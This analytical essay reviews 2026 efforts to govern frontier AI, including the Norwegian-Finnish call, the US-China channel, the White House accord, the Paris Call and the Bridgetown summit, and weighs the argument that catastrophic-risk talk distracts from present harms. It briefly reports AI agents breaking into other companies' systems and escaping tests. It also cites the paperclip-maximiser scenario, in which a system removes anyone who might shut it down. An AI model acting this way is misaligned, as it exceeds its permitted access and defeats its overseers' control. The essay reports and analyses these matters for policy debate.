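The breach of Hugging Face in July and similar incidents at other companies made governments more willing to discuss control. On 21 September, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first demand is that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and enough access for independent evaluators. Companies cannot meet this demand alone, because only a law can make tests mandatory. The second demand is that governments coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region obtain expertise.

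The third demand revives the nuclear model. The leaders want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that can "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

*Setting standards* means writing down what a developer must do and what counts as having done it. A standard might specify which dangerous abilities to test for, how hard testers should try to bring them out, and what precautions a bad result requires. The leaders do not settle whether standards would cover only testing methods or also how much risk a developer may take. Engineers can decide on methods, but the acceptable level of risk is a political choice. If standards covered only methods, an agency might confirm that a company had tested a dangerous model properly, and the company could still release it.

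"Enable verification" is weaker than "verify". It could describe an agency with its own inspectors, or an office that trains private evaluators or publishes methods for national regulators. The vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures, because a government could sign without agreeing to admit inspectors.

This institution would only convene states and leave them to decide what to do, whereas the IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council. The institution would also depend on verification. Someone has to test a model to learn what it can do, so the model would already exist by the time governments met.

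Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. The comparison best suits the IAEA's first years, before the NPT gave it a ban to enforce. The Norwegian-Finnish text likewise contains no promise by states to limit what they or their companies build. It is also not binding, and governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out.

The call began with 20 countries and the European Commission as signatories. The official list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same total of 20 countries and the Commission. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, which may include a new signatory or count Finland twice. Shortly before the Bridgetown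 summit in November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, put the total at 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were absent at the launch. South Korea's absence matters for enforcement because two of the three makers of fast AI memory are based there, though the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, did sign. The first list is also discouraging for Chesterman and Hall's plan to start an agency without waiting for the superpowers, since it included only Singapore among their five suggested founders.

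At least eight of the countries that signed at the launch, including Norway and Finland, also belong to Pax Silica. They evidently see no conflict between joining an American group that warns against restriction and signing a call for control. They may be right for now, because neither commitment yet requires them to restrict anything.

### Washington, Beijing and six companies

Four days after the Norwegian-Finnish launch, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, both of which describe these arrangements. The White House account calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese account uses "AI". *Before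 the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that there was no formal AI agreement.

The channel could be useful in a case like the July breach. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack, but Beijing would need a reason to believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called a hotline a possible "step in the right direction" but said it was unclear how either side would give that assurance. Logs or test results that the other side could check might help, though a government may not want to hand them over in a crisis.

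The two governments also had not said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He warned against illusions about their differences, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

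This arrangement borrows from the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, rather than from the IAEA. The hotline did not require either country to admit inspectors. The NPT followed five years later, but one example is weak evidence that hotlines lead to treaties. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, whom The Straits Times also quotes, called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. They signed a symbolic peace declaration, which Vladimir Putin also signed, but reached no arms-control deal.

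At home, Trump chose self-regulation. On 29 September he and six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the agreement as mainly self-regulation, and nobody can enforce it in court.

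The accord resembles corporate financial auditing more than it does the IAEA or the IPCC. But financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply, and courts and regulators can penalize them. Without agreed standards, an AI auditor would have to decide what counts as a satisfactory result, possibly while working for a company that wants to pass.

### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November, Macron gathered about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, ten companies, and four civil-society organisations or their representatives. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed. According to Stanciuc's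 *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta had made public commitments on safety six weeks earlier by signing Trump's accord.

The Paris Call contains more specific promises than the Norwegian-Finnish text. Its signatories promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks, give qualified outside evaluators access and build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

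CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak. The text sets no shared limit on risk, and the French presidency's announcement had no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards, but only those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. This promise adds very little if a company's home government has no such standards.

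Counts of the signatories differ. Ten companies signed, but some reports mention seven, the number whose executives took part in the meeting. By 20 November, Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers. Three days later, according to dpa-AFX, Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. One late signature of each kind would explain the difference. Five of the first six states had also signed the Norwegian-Finnish call at its launch, so the two texts' supporters partly overlap.

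Macron made his most consequential proposal afterwards, in a video message to Bridgetown, when he argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets. Ignoring such a rule would be costly for Google and Meta. The idea resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries outside the treaty, and Trager and colleagues' proposal to bar AI goods from countries without adequate rules. But France shares a single market with the rest of the EU and would need its partners' support. No EU representative was on the list of participants at his Paris meeting, according to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*.

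The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. In September, 135 leaders had raised AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres asked member states to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. Some reports, such as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), describe this as a call to begin talks, while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he urged states to develop the framework within a year. He seems to have asked for talks to begin now and produce a framework in 2027.

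Gill said before the summit that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. In his opening speech, Guterres rejected a single model for everyone and asked for common terms, comparable assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM (2026). He also wanted countries to learn to test AI under local conditions. He called for independent checks on advanced models, but did not say who would carry them out or whether a developer could refuse.

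The hosts' closing statement included no firm funding commitments, Berliner Zeitung reported. Guterres had proposed a fund to help countries build AI expertise, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the statement named no donors. The target is about three-quarters of what richer countries have paid into the ozone fund over its lifetime. There was no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing either. The summit left out military AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the framework.

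### What the initiatives borrow

| Initiative | Binding force | Verification | Members | Money | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | None, since it is a forum | None | 163 country delegations at the first meeting | A proposed fund for AI expertise | Climate conferences |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | None | A future institution would "enable" it | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch, 32 and the Commission by late November | None | IAEA |
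| US-China dialogue and channel | Two public announcements, no formal agreement | None | United States and China | None announced | Cold War hotline |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors | US president and six companies | None announced | Company auditing |
| Paris Call | Voluntary, without penalties | Independent evaluators | Six states and ten companies at launch, 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders by Macron's later count | None announced | Neither nuclear nor climate |
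| Bridgetown framework | None, and no text yet | Independent oversight, still undefined | Open to all UN members | Same proposed fund, $3 billion target, no named donors | Climate framework and national plans |

The Norwegian-Finnish call borrows the most from the IAEA, but it leaves out inspection rights and a treaty against which inspectors could check compliance. Guterres's framework borrows from climate diplomacy, with a broad forum first, national measures that others can compare, and money for poorer countries. It only partly resembles pledge and review, because states have not yet agreed to set themselves targets.

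Fewer countries take part as the demands become more specific. Countries only had to attend the Global Dialogue, and 163 sent delegations. Thirty-two states support exploring an institution, and about half as many have endorsed the promises made in Paris. The gap may be partly due to timing, as the Paris Call was only two weeks old when Macron gave his figure. The 32 states do not necessarily support an inspectorate. Japan attended the Paris meeting but did not sign at first, and its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

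The United States and China have so far accepted talks with each other but resisted outside oversight, so an IAEA for AI with power over frontier developers is unlikely under their present leaders. Other governments can still agree on tests, incident reports and conditions for selling AI in their own markets. Their leverage over developers would depend on how much the companies wanted to sell there.

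### Whether to enforce existing law first

The Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch thinks the search for a new institution is a distraction from what governments could do now. Responding to the Norwegian-Finnish call, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. He said a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, and to hold developers liable. In his comments in cash.ch, he said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

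He has a good case on timing. Formal UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2017, and shortly before Bridgetown, governments extended them to 2028. Hacking law is a less certain remedy. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and a developer whose agent escaped from a test can say that nobody meant it to. The EU's AI Act is more promising because the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for negligence. The maximum fine for the largest providers is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so only a company with an annual turnover above about €33 billion could face a fine of €1 billion.

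Supporters of international action reply that national enforcement leaves many people unprotected. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the Norwegian-Finnish call because the risks cross borders and safeguards need international cooperation. Gill pointed out that high-income countries together have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. A European fine would not compensate the bank, and a Barbadian court might find it hard to collect from a company in California.

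The two approaches can proceed together. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that countries should handle what they can at home and leave cross-border work to the UN, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. Spielkamp's approach could produce results sooner in Europe. In the United States, it faces the same obstacle as a new agency, which is Trump's reluctance to add guardrails. He said in September that he feared losing the American lead.

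Mottley also wants a switch that would let her government turn off any AI system it buys. Barbados can make this a condition of purchase and needs no treaty or prosecution to do so. But it is a small customer, and a seller might give up the sale rather than agree.

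## The argument that catastrophic-risk talk distracts, and the replies

AlgorithmWatch's director called the search for a new AI institution a distraction, repeating a charge that critics of the industry have made since the spring of 2023. In a letter that March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*). The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, who wrote a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, liked some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media. But in a reply quoted by Techdirt, they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the debate towards imagined digital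 minds.

The best-known version of the charge is a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*. Its central passage appears in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors argued that doomsday talk does damage in two ways. The idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk while other communities are left out. Amba Kak, AI Now's director, told the journal that the industry's open letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editors wanted the UK's coming summit to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), quoted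 that request with exasperation and objected that the editors had dismissed the larger risk without engaging with it.

Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender went further in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, print edition, February 2024). The real harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They describe AI's potential to wipe out humanity as imagined. They also say that talk of extinction misleads governments, as company laboratories and industry-funded academics publish "junk science" about how intelligent their models are, and people who fear extinction then cite it.

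Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, helped show in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, against less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), she argued that putting hypothetical dangers above existing harms draws money and legislators' attention away from people AI already hurts. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, made a similar case in *The Atlantic* in October 2023, in *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues object in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that Buolamwini shifts between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary. Bristow and colleagues explain that critics like Buolamwini often use "existential" for a threat to the existence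 of a particular person or community.

### Existential risk as an industry strategy

Some critics think AI companies use talk of catastrophic risk to distract people on purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in the AlgorithmWatch article *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied this tactic. Meta and YouTube were still using it in court in 2026, when they argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead advertise a huge future risk, which makes current risks seem small and suggests that only the companies can control the technology.

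Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. A 2021 European Commission document does not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the companies' voluntary rules. He adds that she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months afterwards. This part of his argument is shaky, because the Commission proposed the main delays to the Act only in November 2025 and defended them as good for competitiveness.

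He also notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in 2023 observed one. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made the same point that year, saying that some of the people issuing warnings could have paused AI themselves. This is a fair comment on their conduct but weak evidence about their beliefs. An executive who sincerely feared the technology might still carry on if he expected a less careful rival to overtake him.

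Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed the story's power than planned it in a secret meeting. He identifies a motive and a sequence of events, but has nothing like the internal documents that eventually exposed the tobacco companies. The theory also doesn't easily explain people like Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

### What critics have said since the 2026 break-ins

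The Hugging Face breach and the similar incidents that followed it split the industry's critics. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in the left-wing magazine The Nation, lists hacks by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and tells readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Others repeated the old charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Lennard (2026) made it in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in September after Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms, and found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. She also acknowledged that AI shares had just fallen, which counts against the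 view that the warnings were a sales pitch.

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows the term "accountability sink" for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to. Discussing what an AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do. This idea fits the breach quite well, because "the agents escaped" and "the company tested them without adequate containment" describe the same event, and the UN's scientific panel pointed to neglected cybersecurity.

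In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that broadcasters treat anyone from an AI company as an authority. He quotes Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks it is a mistake to build regulations "around a future fantasy". But AI agents have broken into other companies' computers, which is a present harm and also somewhat like what people who fear a loss of control predicted. The break-ins don't show that extinction is likely, but they make it harder to maintain, as Hanna and Bender did in 2024, that language models have no ability to reason. A regulator who dealt with the break-ins would be governing "the technology in front of us", as Stilgoe asks.

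### Five claims that need different evidence

Most of these texts conflate several claims. The texts contain at least five, and any one of them could be true while the others were false.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | How that evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Less public concern about present harms | Experiments in which people read about extinction, present harms or neither | One article may not affect people as years of headlines do |
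| Less news coverage | Article counts over time | They don't reveal what editors would otherwise have printed |
| Less research money and talent | Grants, career moves, and the alternatives that funders and researchers considered | New donors may bring money that would never have gone to present harms |
| Less law | Drafts, amendments and the reasons legislators give | Public reasons can be pretexts |
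| Rules that favour large firms | Compliance costs by size of firm, and lobbying records | A large firm may support a rule for several reasons |

Talk of catastrophic risk is said to reduce *public concern* about present harms by making them look small. According to BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), threats such as misinformation and algorithmic bias appear "trifling" beside human annihilation. That is plausible, but worry can also spread. Someone who learns that AI might be very dangerous may become more suspicious of the program that screens her job application. We can't tell from psychology alone which effect is larger, so Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments.

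News coverage depends on limited space and on whom reporters call. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* covers a paper by ethicists who blame technology leaders for monopolising the discussion and reporters for inviting them. Bristow and colleagues add a commercial motive, since dramatic stories attract readers. A long interview about extinction might take the place of a story about wrongful arrests, but it might also replace one unrelated to AI.

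The same uncertainty applies to research money and talent. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that people worried about extinction are better organised, recruit students more successfully and place sympathisers in influential jobs. These advantages harm research on discrimination only if those students and donors would otherwise have supported it. A student who goes into AI safety might otherwise have worked on fairness or at an advertising company.

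Talk of catastrophic risk could lead to less law on current AI in two ways. Legislators may spend scarce time on future systems, or companies may use promises about future dangers to escape duties over their current products. As an example of the second, Hanna and Bender cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

The claim about *large firms* rests on fixed costs. If safety paperwork costs €10 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €20 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns €100 million. Bristow and colleagues describe the suspicion that big companies welcome such rules because they keep competitors out. Whether the rules do this depends on their design. A compute threshold set high enough exempts small developers, as OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have done. Accusing catastrophic-risk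 talk of producing both too little law and too much is also a little odd, because the two charges are compatible only if companies want strict licences for future rivals and few duties for the products they already sell.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, makes a different complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who wanted to slow AI down gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He thinks this contributed to the use of unreliable systems in war. If he is right, warnings about extinction have made a catastrophe more likely, and even people who care only about preventing one should object to them. But he wrote before the summer's break-ins, and he does not separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products, which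 were impressive enough to attract investment and military interest on their own.

### The Distraction Argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues wanted to give the critics' case the scrutiny that academic philosophers had mostly not given it. They reconstruct it as follows, slightly shortened here:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - a. It increases hype and investment in AI.
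   - b. Technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation.
   - c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - d. Political leaders focus their bills on possible future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing real harms caused by AI today.
3. Therefore, the talk distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

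On investment (1a), they accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but reply that the release of ChatGPT could explain both the money and the fear. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the correlation as proof. It does not rule out that the fear also increased investment, and they do not estimate by how much.

On executives (1b), they answer that academics, politicians and others also signed the extinction statement, that executives were already powerful, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down risks. But the list of signatories doesn't show who got meetings with ministers, which is what matters for this premise.

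Their evidence on corporate framing (1c) is the thinnest. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. He was responding to a scandal he could hardly ignore, so the episode is weak evidence of which risks companies raise when they choose the subject. Swoboda and colleagues also mention whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators, but a company could do that and still talk about extinction in public.

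For legislation (1d), they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This shows that a legislature can handle both subjects in one session, but not what else legislators would have passed with the time they spent on the vetoed bill. Newsom signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk a year later.

Against premise 2, they argue that attention and money are not always in fixed supply. They cite data Erich Grunewald collected in 2023, which suggest that interest in present harms did not fall as talk of extinction grew. But they concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data can reduce present harms, but on some views of existential risk it would do little to reduce that risk, so a laboratory might have to choose which to work on.

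The reconstruction is also easier to refute than the critics' own case. Premise 1 joins the four effects with "and", so it fails if any one of them is missing, whereas a critic needs only one effect that distracts. None of the four is the contrast effect or the competition for researchers, so two of the five claims are barely in the argument. Swoboda and colleagues also excuse the UK summit's emphasis on existential risk by comparing it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But habitat loss has its own UN convention and conferences, so the comparison would help them only if present AI harms had a comparable forum in 2023.

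Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter provoked much of the criticism. This doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong, but readers who trust executives' warnings less because of their interests should trust this paper somewhat less too. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". That is reasonable given the evidence they had, but it doesn't show that the claims are false.

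### How small a probability can be set aside

The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature* on a different point. His *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which grew out of Price and Connelly's *Nature and the Machines* (2023), starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

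As a warning, he cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had argued that the cold would make the launch too dangerous, but managers overruled them. NASA's management claimed to aim for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

For AI, Price borrows a stricter standard from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggests 1 in 10 million as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. By that standard, a person could set aside the risk of extinction only if they were 99.99999 per cent sure that it wouldn't happen.

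The benchmark has a problem with units. The aviation figure is a risk per flight, and Price does not say what corresponds to a flight. If he means each new frontier model and companies release 100 a year, the acceptable risk becomes 1 in 100,000 a year. Nor does the figure allow for the difference in scale. An airliner with 150 people on board and a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing has an expected toll of 0.000015 deaths, assuming nobody survives a crash. With eight billion lives at stake, the probability that gives the same expected toll is:

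0.000015 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵

That is about 1 in 500 trillion. Nobody could show that any powerful technology is that safe, so a rule that multiplied deaths by probability would forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets a man's wallet by promising him an absurdly large reward that the man cannot rule out.

Price replies that the problem doesn't arise here because the probabilities that experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, which is a million times Price's benchmark. Even if Hubinger exaggerates by a factor of 1,000, the risk is still 1,000 times higher than the benchmark allows.

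Critics can fairly say that such numbers are guesses, and Bender would add that working at an AI company does not make someone an expert on the fate of humanity. But the uncertainty doesn't help them much, because they would need to be nearly certain to dismiss the risk, and none of their texts contains an argument strong enough to justify that. Price is right that *Nature* had no basis for telling people to stop talking about the subject.

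His rule doesn't settle how much attention the risk should get, however. A budget should depend on how far an extra million pounds would reduce a risk, as well as on how large the risk is. A million pounds spent on checking welfare software might spare a known number of families a wrongful cut in benefits. The same sum spent on preventing extinction could do far more good, or could achieve nothing if nobody knows how to use it. Price recognises that money and time are limited, and he recommends planning for both kinds of risk together.

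His reasoning also creates the contrast that worries critics, because almost any present harm looks small next to the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by eight billion lives. Even if the calculation is sound, it may make people careless about harms such as wrongful arrests.

Whether a risk is real and whether talk of it distracts are therefore separate questions. COVID-19 was real, and some writers warned that governments' focus on it drew attention away from climate change and nuclear proliferation. The prediction that the world would end in December 2012 was false, and it doesn't seem to have diverted funding from any present problem. Hanna and Bender treat the questions together, as if the danger had to be imaginary for the talk to mislead regulators. Lennard separates them. She makes her charge "regardless of what these CEOs and their employees actually believe", and it would stand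 even if the danger were proved real. Proof that nobody was distracted wouldn't settle whether AI might kill everyone.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* shows that people can doubt AI will cause extinction without being complacent. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Its two authors are sceptical of such estimates and see little evidence that agents act of their own volition, but they point out that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware. They would rather examine each path to a catastrophe than argue about the total probability.

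### Views that reject the division

Several philosophers and computer scientists think the choice between present harms and existential risk is false. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

A *decisive* risk is the possibility that a single sudden event causes such a catastrophe. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over factories and power stations to get more resources for making paperclips, and removes anyone who might turn it off, since that would stop production. It can do this without malice because its goal doesn't take people into account.

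An *accumulative* risk is a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers control networks of household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because people no longer trust what they hear, governments struggle to restore order or coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

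On this view, an official who fights disinformation is also working against existential risk. Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for the two types of risk. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators monitor threats to the whole banking system.

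An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, so a failure in one region spreads quickly, as COVID-19 did. But connections also speed up recovery, as when scientists in several countries developed and tested COVID-19 vaccines within a year. The scenario shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Its simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would also be a catastrophe even in a healthy society.

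Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that AI already is, or soon could be, an existential risk factor. They mean something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduces people's ability to respond to one, even if it would not cause one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example. Recommendation algorithms spread false claims about vaccines, which would make a worse pandemic harder to stop. Competition over AI raises tension between nuclear powers and gives developers an incentive to neglect safety. Surveillance systems could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which would count as an existential catastrophe under their definition.

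None of this requires a superintelligent machine. The weakness is that their diagram of causes doesn't show how strong any of them is, and the strengths must differ enormously. They cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is about five billionths of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, so it adds to climate risk, but negligibly. Today's models take far more energy, and the whole technology industry's share was already 3 per cent or more in 2020. The path from AI rivalry to nuclear war could matter far more, but they don't estimate its probability either.

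People on both sides of the debate argue that work on present harms could also help prevent existential risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which is sceptical of superintelligence, makes this argument and notes that a flawed, not very intelligent program in a nuclear command system could kill millions. Brauner and Chan, who take extinction seriously, make a similar argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article in TIME.

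The overlap has limits, since Kasirzadeh herself says that not all social risks have existential implications. An employer who uses software to cheat warehouse workers out of an hour's pay wrongs them, but probably doesn't bring civilisation closer to collapse. The critics want that employer stopped for the workers' sake, but officials who valued work on present harms only because it helps prevent extinction would have a reason to ignore the case.

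Bristow and colleagues reject the division on different grounds. In the stereotypes they describe, the "ethics" camp cares about bias and inequality, thinks these problems have social roots and dismisses talk of runaway machines as hype. The "alignment" camp cares about extinction, thinks the problem is technical and believes the hype. Real people combine these views in many ways, and they list other groups that fit neither camp, such as open-source developers and security professionals. Both camps also tend to distrust technology companies, support regulation and worry that design mistakes made now will be hard to reverse.

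The largest remaining difference is how probable people think an uncontrollable AI is, which affects how they judge everything from budgets to one another's good faith. They also differ in values. Someone who wants to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, will set different priorities from someone who thinks the worst-off have the first claim, even if they agree on every probability. Bristow and colleagues have no survey of how common mixed views are, and they withhold some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check all the complaints they report. Their advice to test disputed claims empirically is still sensible. The existence of people with mixed views does not refute the distraction hypothesis, because a funder who holds such views still has to divide a budget.

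### The same charge in reverse

People who fear a catastrophe worry that dealing only with algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, as Bristow and colleagues report. Talk of present harms could distract from catastrophic risks through the same mechanisms. A voter who hears mostly about deepfakes may conclude that AI is a nuisance like spam. Legislators may pass a law against deepfakes and feel that they have dealt with AI. A grant for auditing hiring software can't also pay for tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

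Newsom's veto of the catastrophic-risk bill is some of the best evidence for this claim, because he gave concern about other harms as a reason for it. He argued that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. But he also said that it could burden California's companies and hold back innovation, so the other harms may not have been the deciding reason. Kayser-Bril faces the same difficulty with von der Leyen's speech, and it would be inconsistent to accept one case as proof and dismiss the other.

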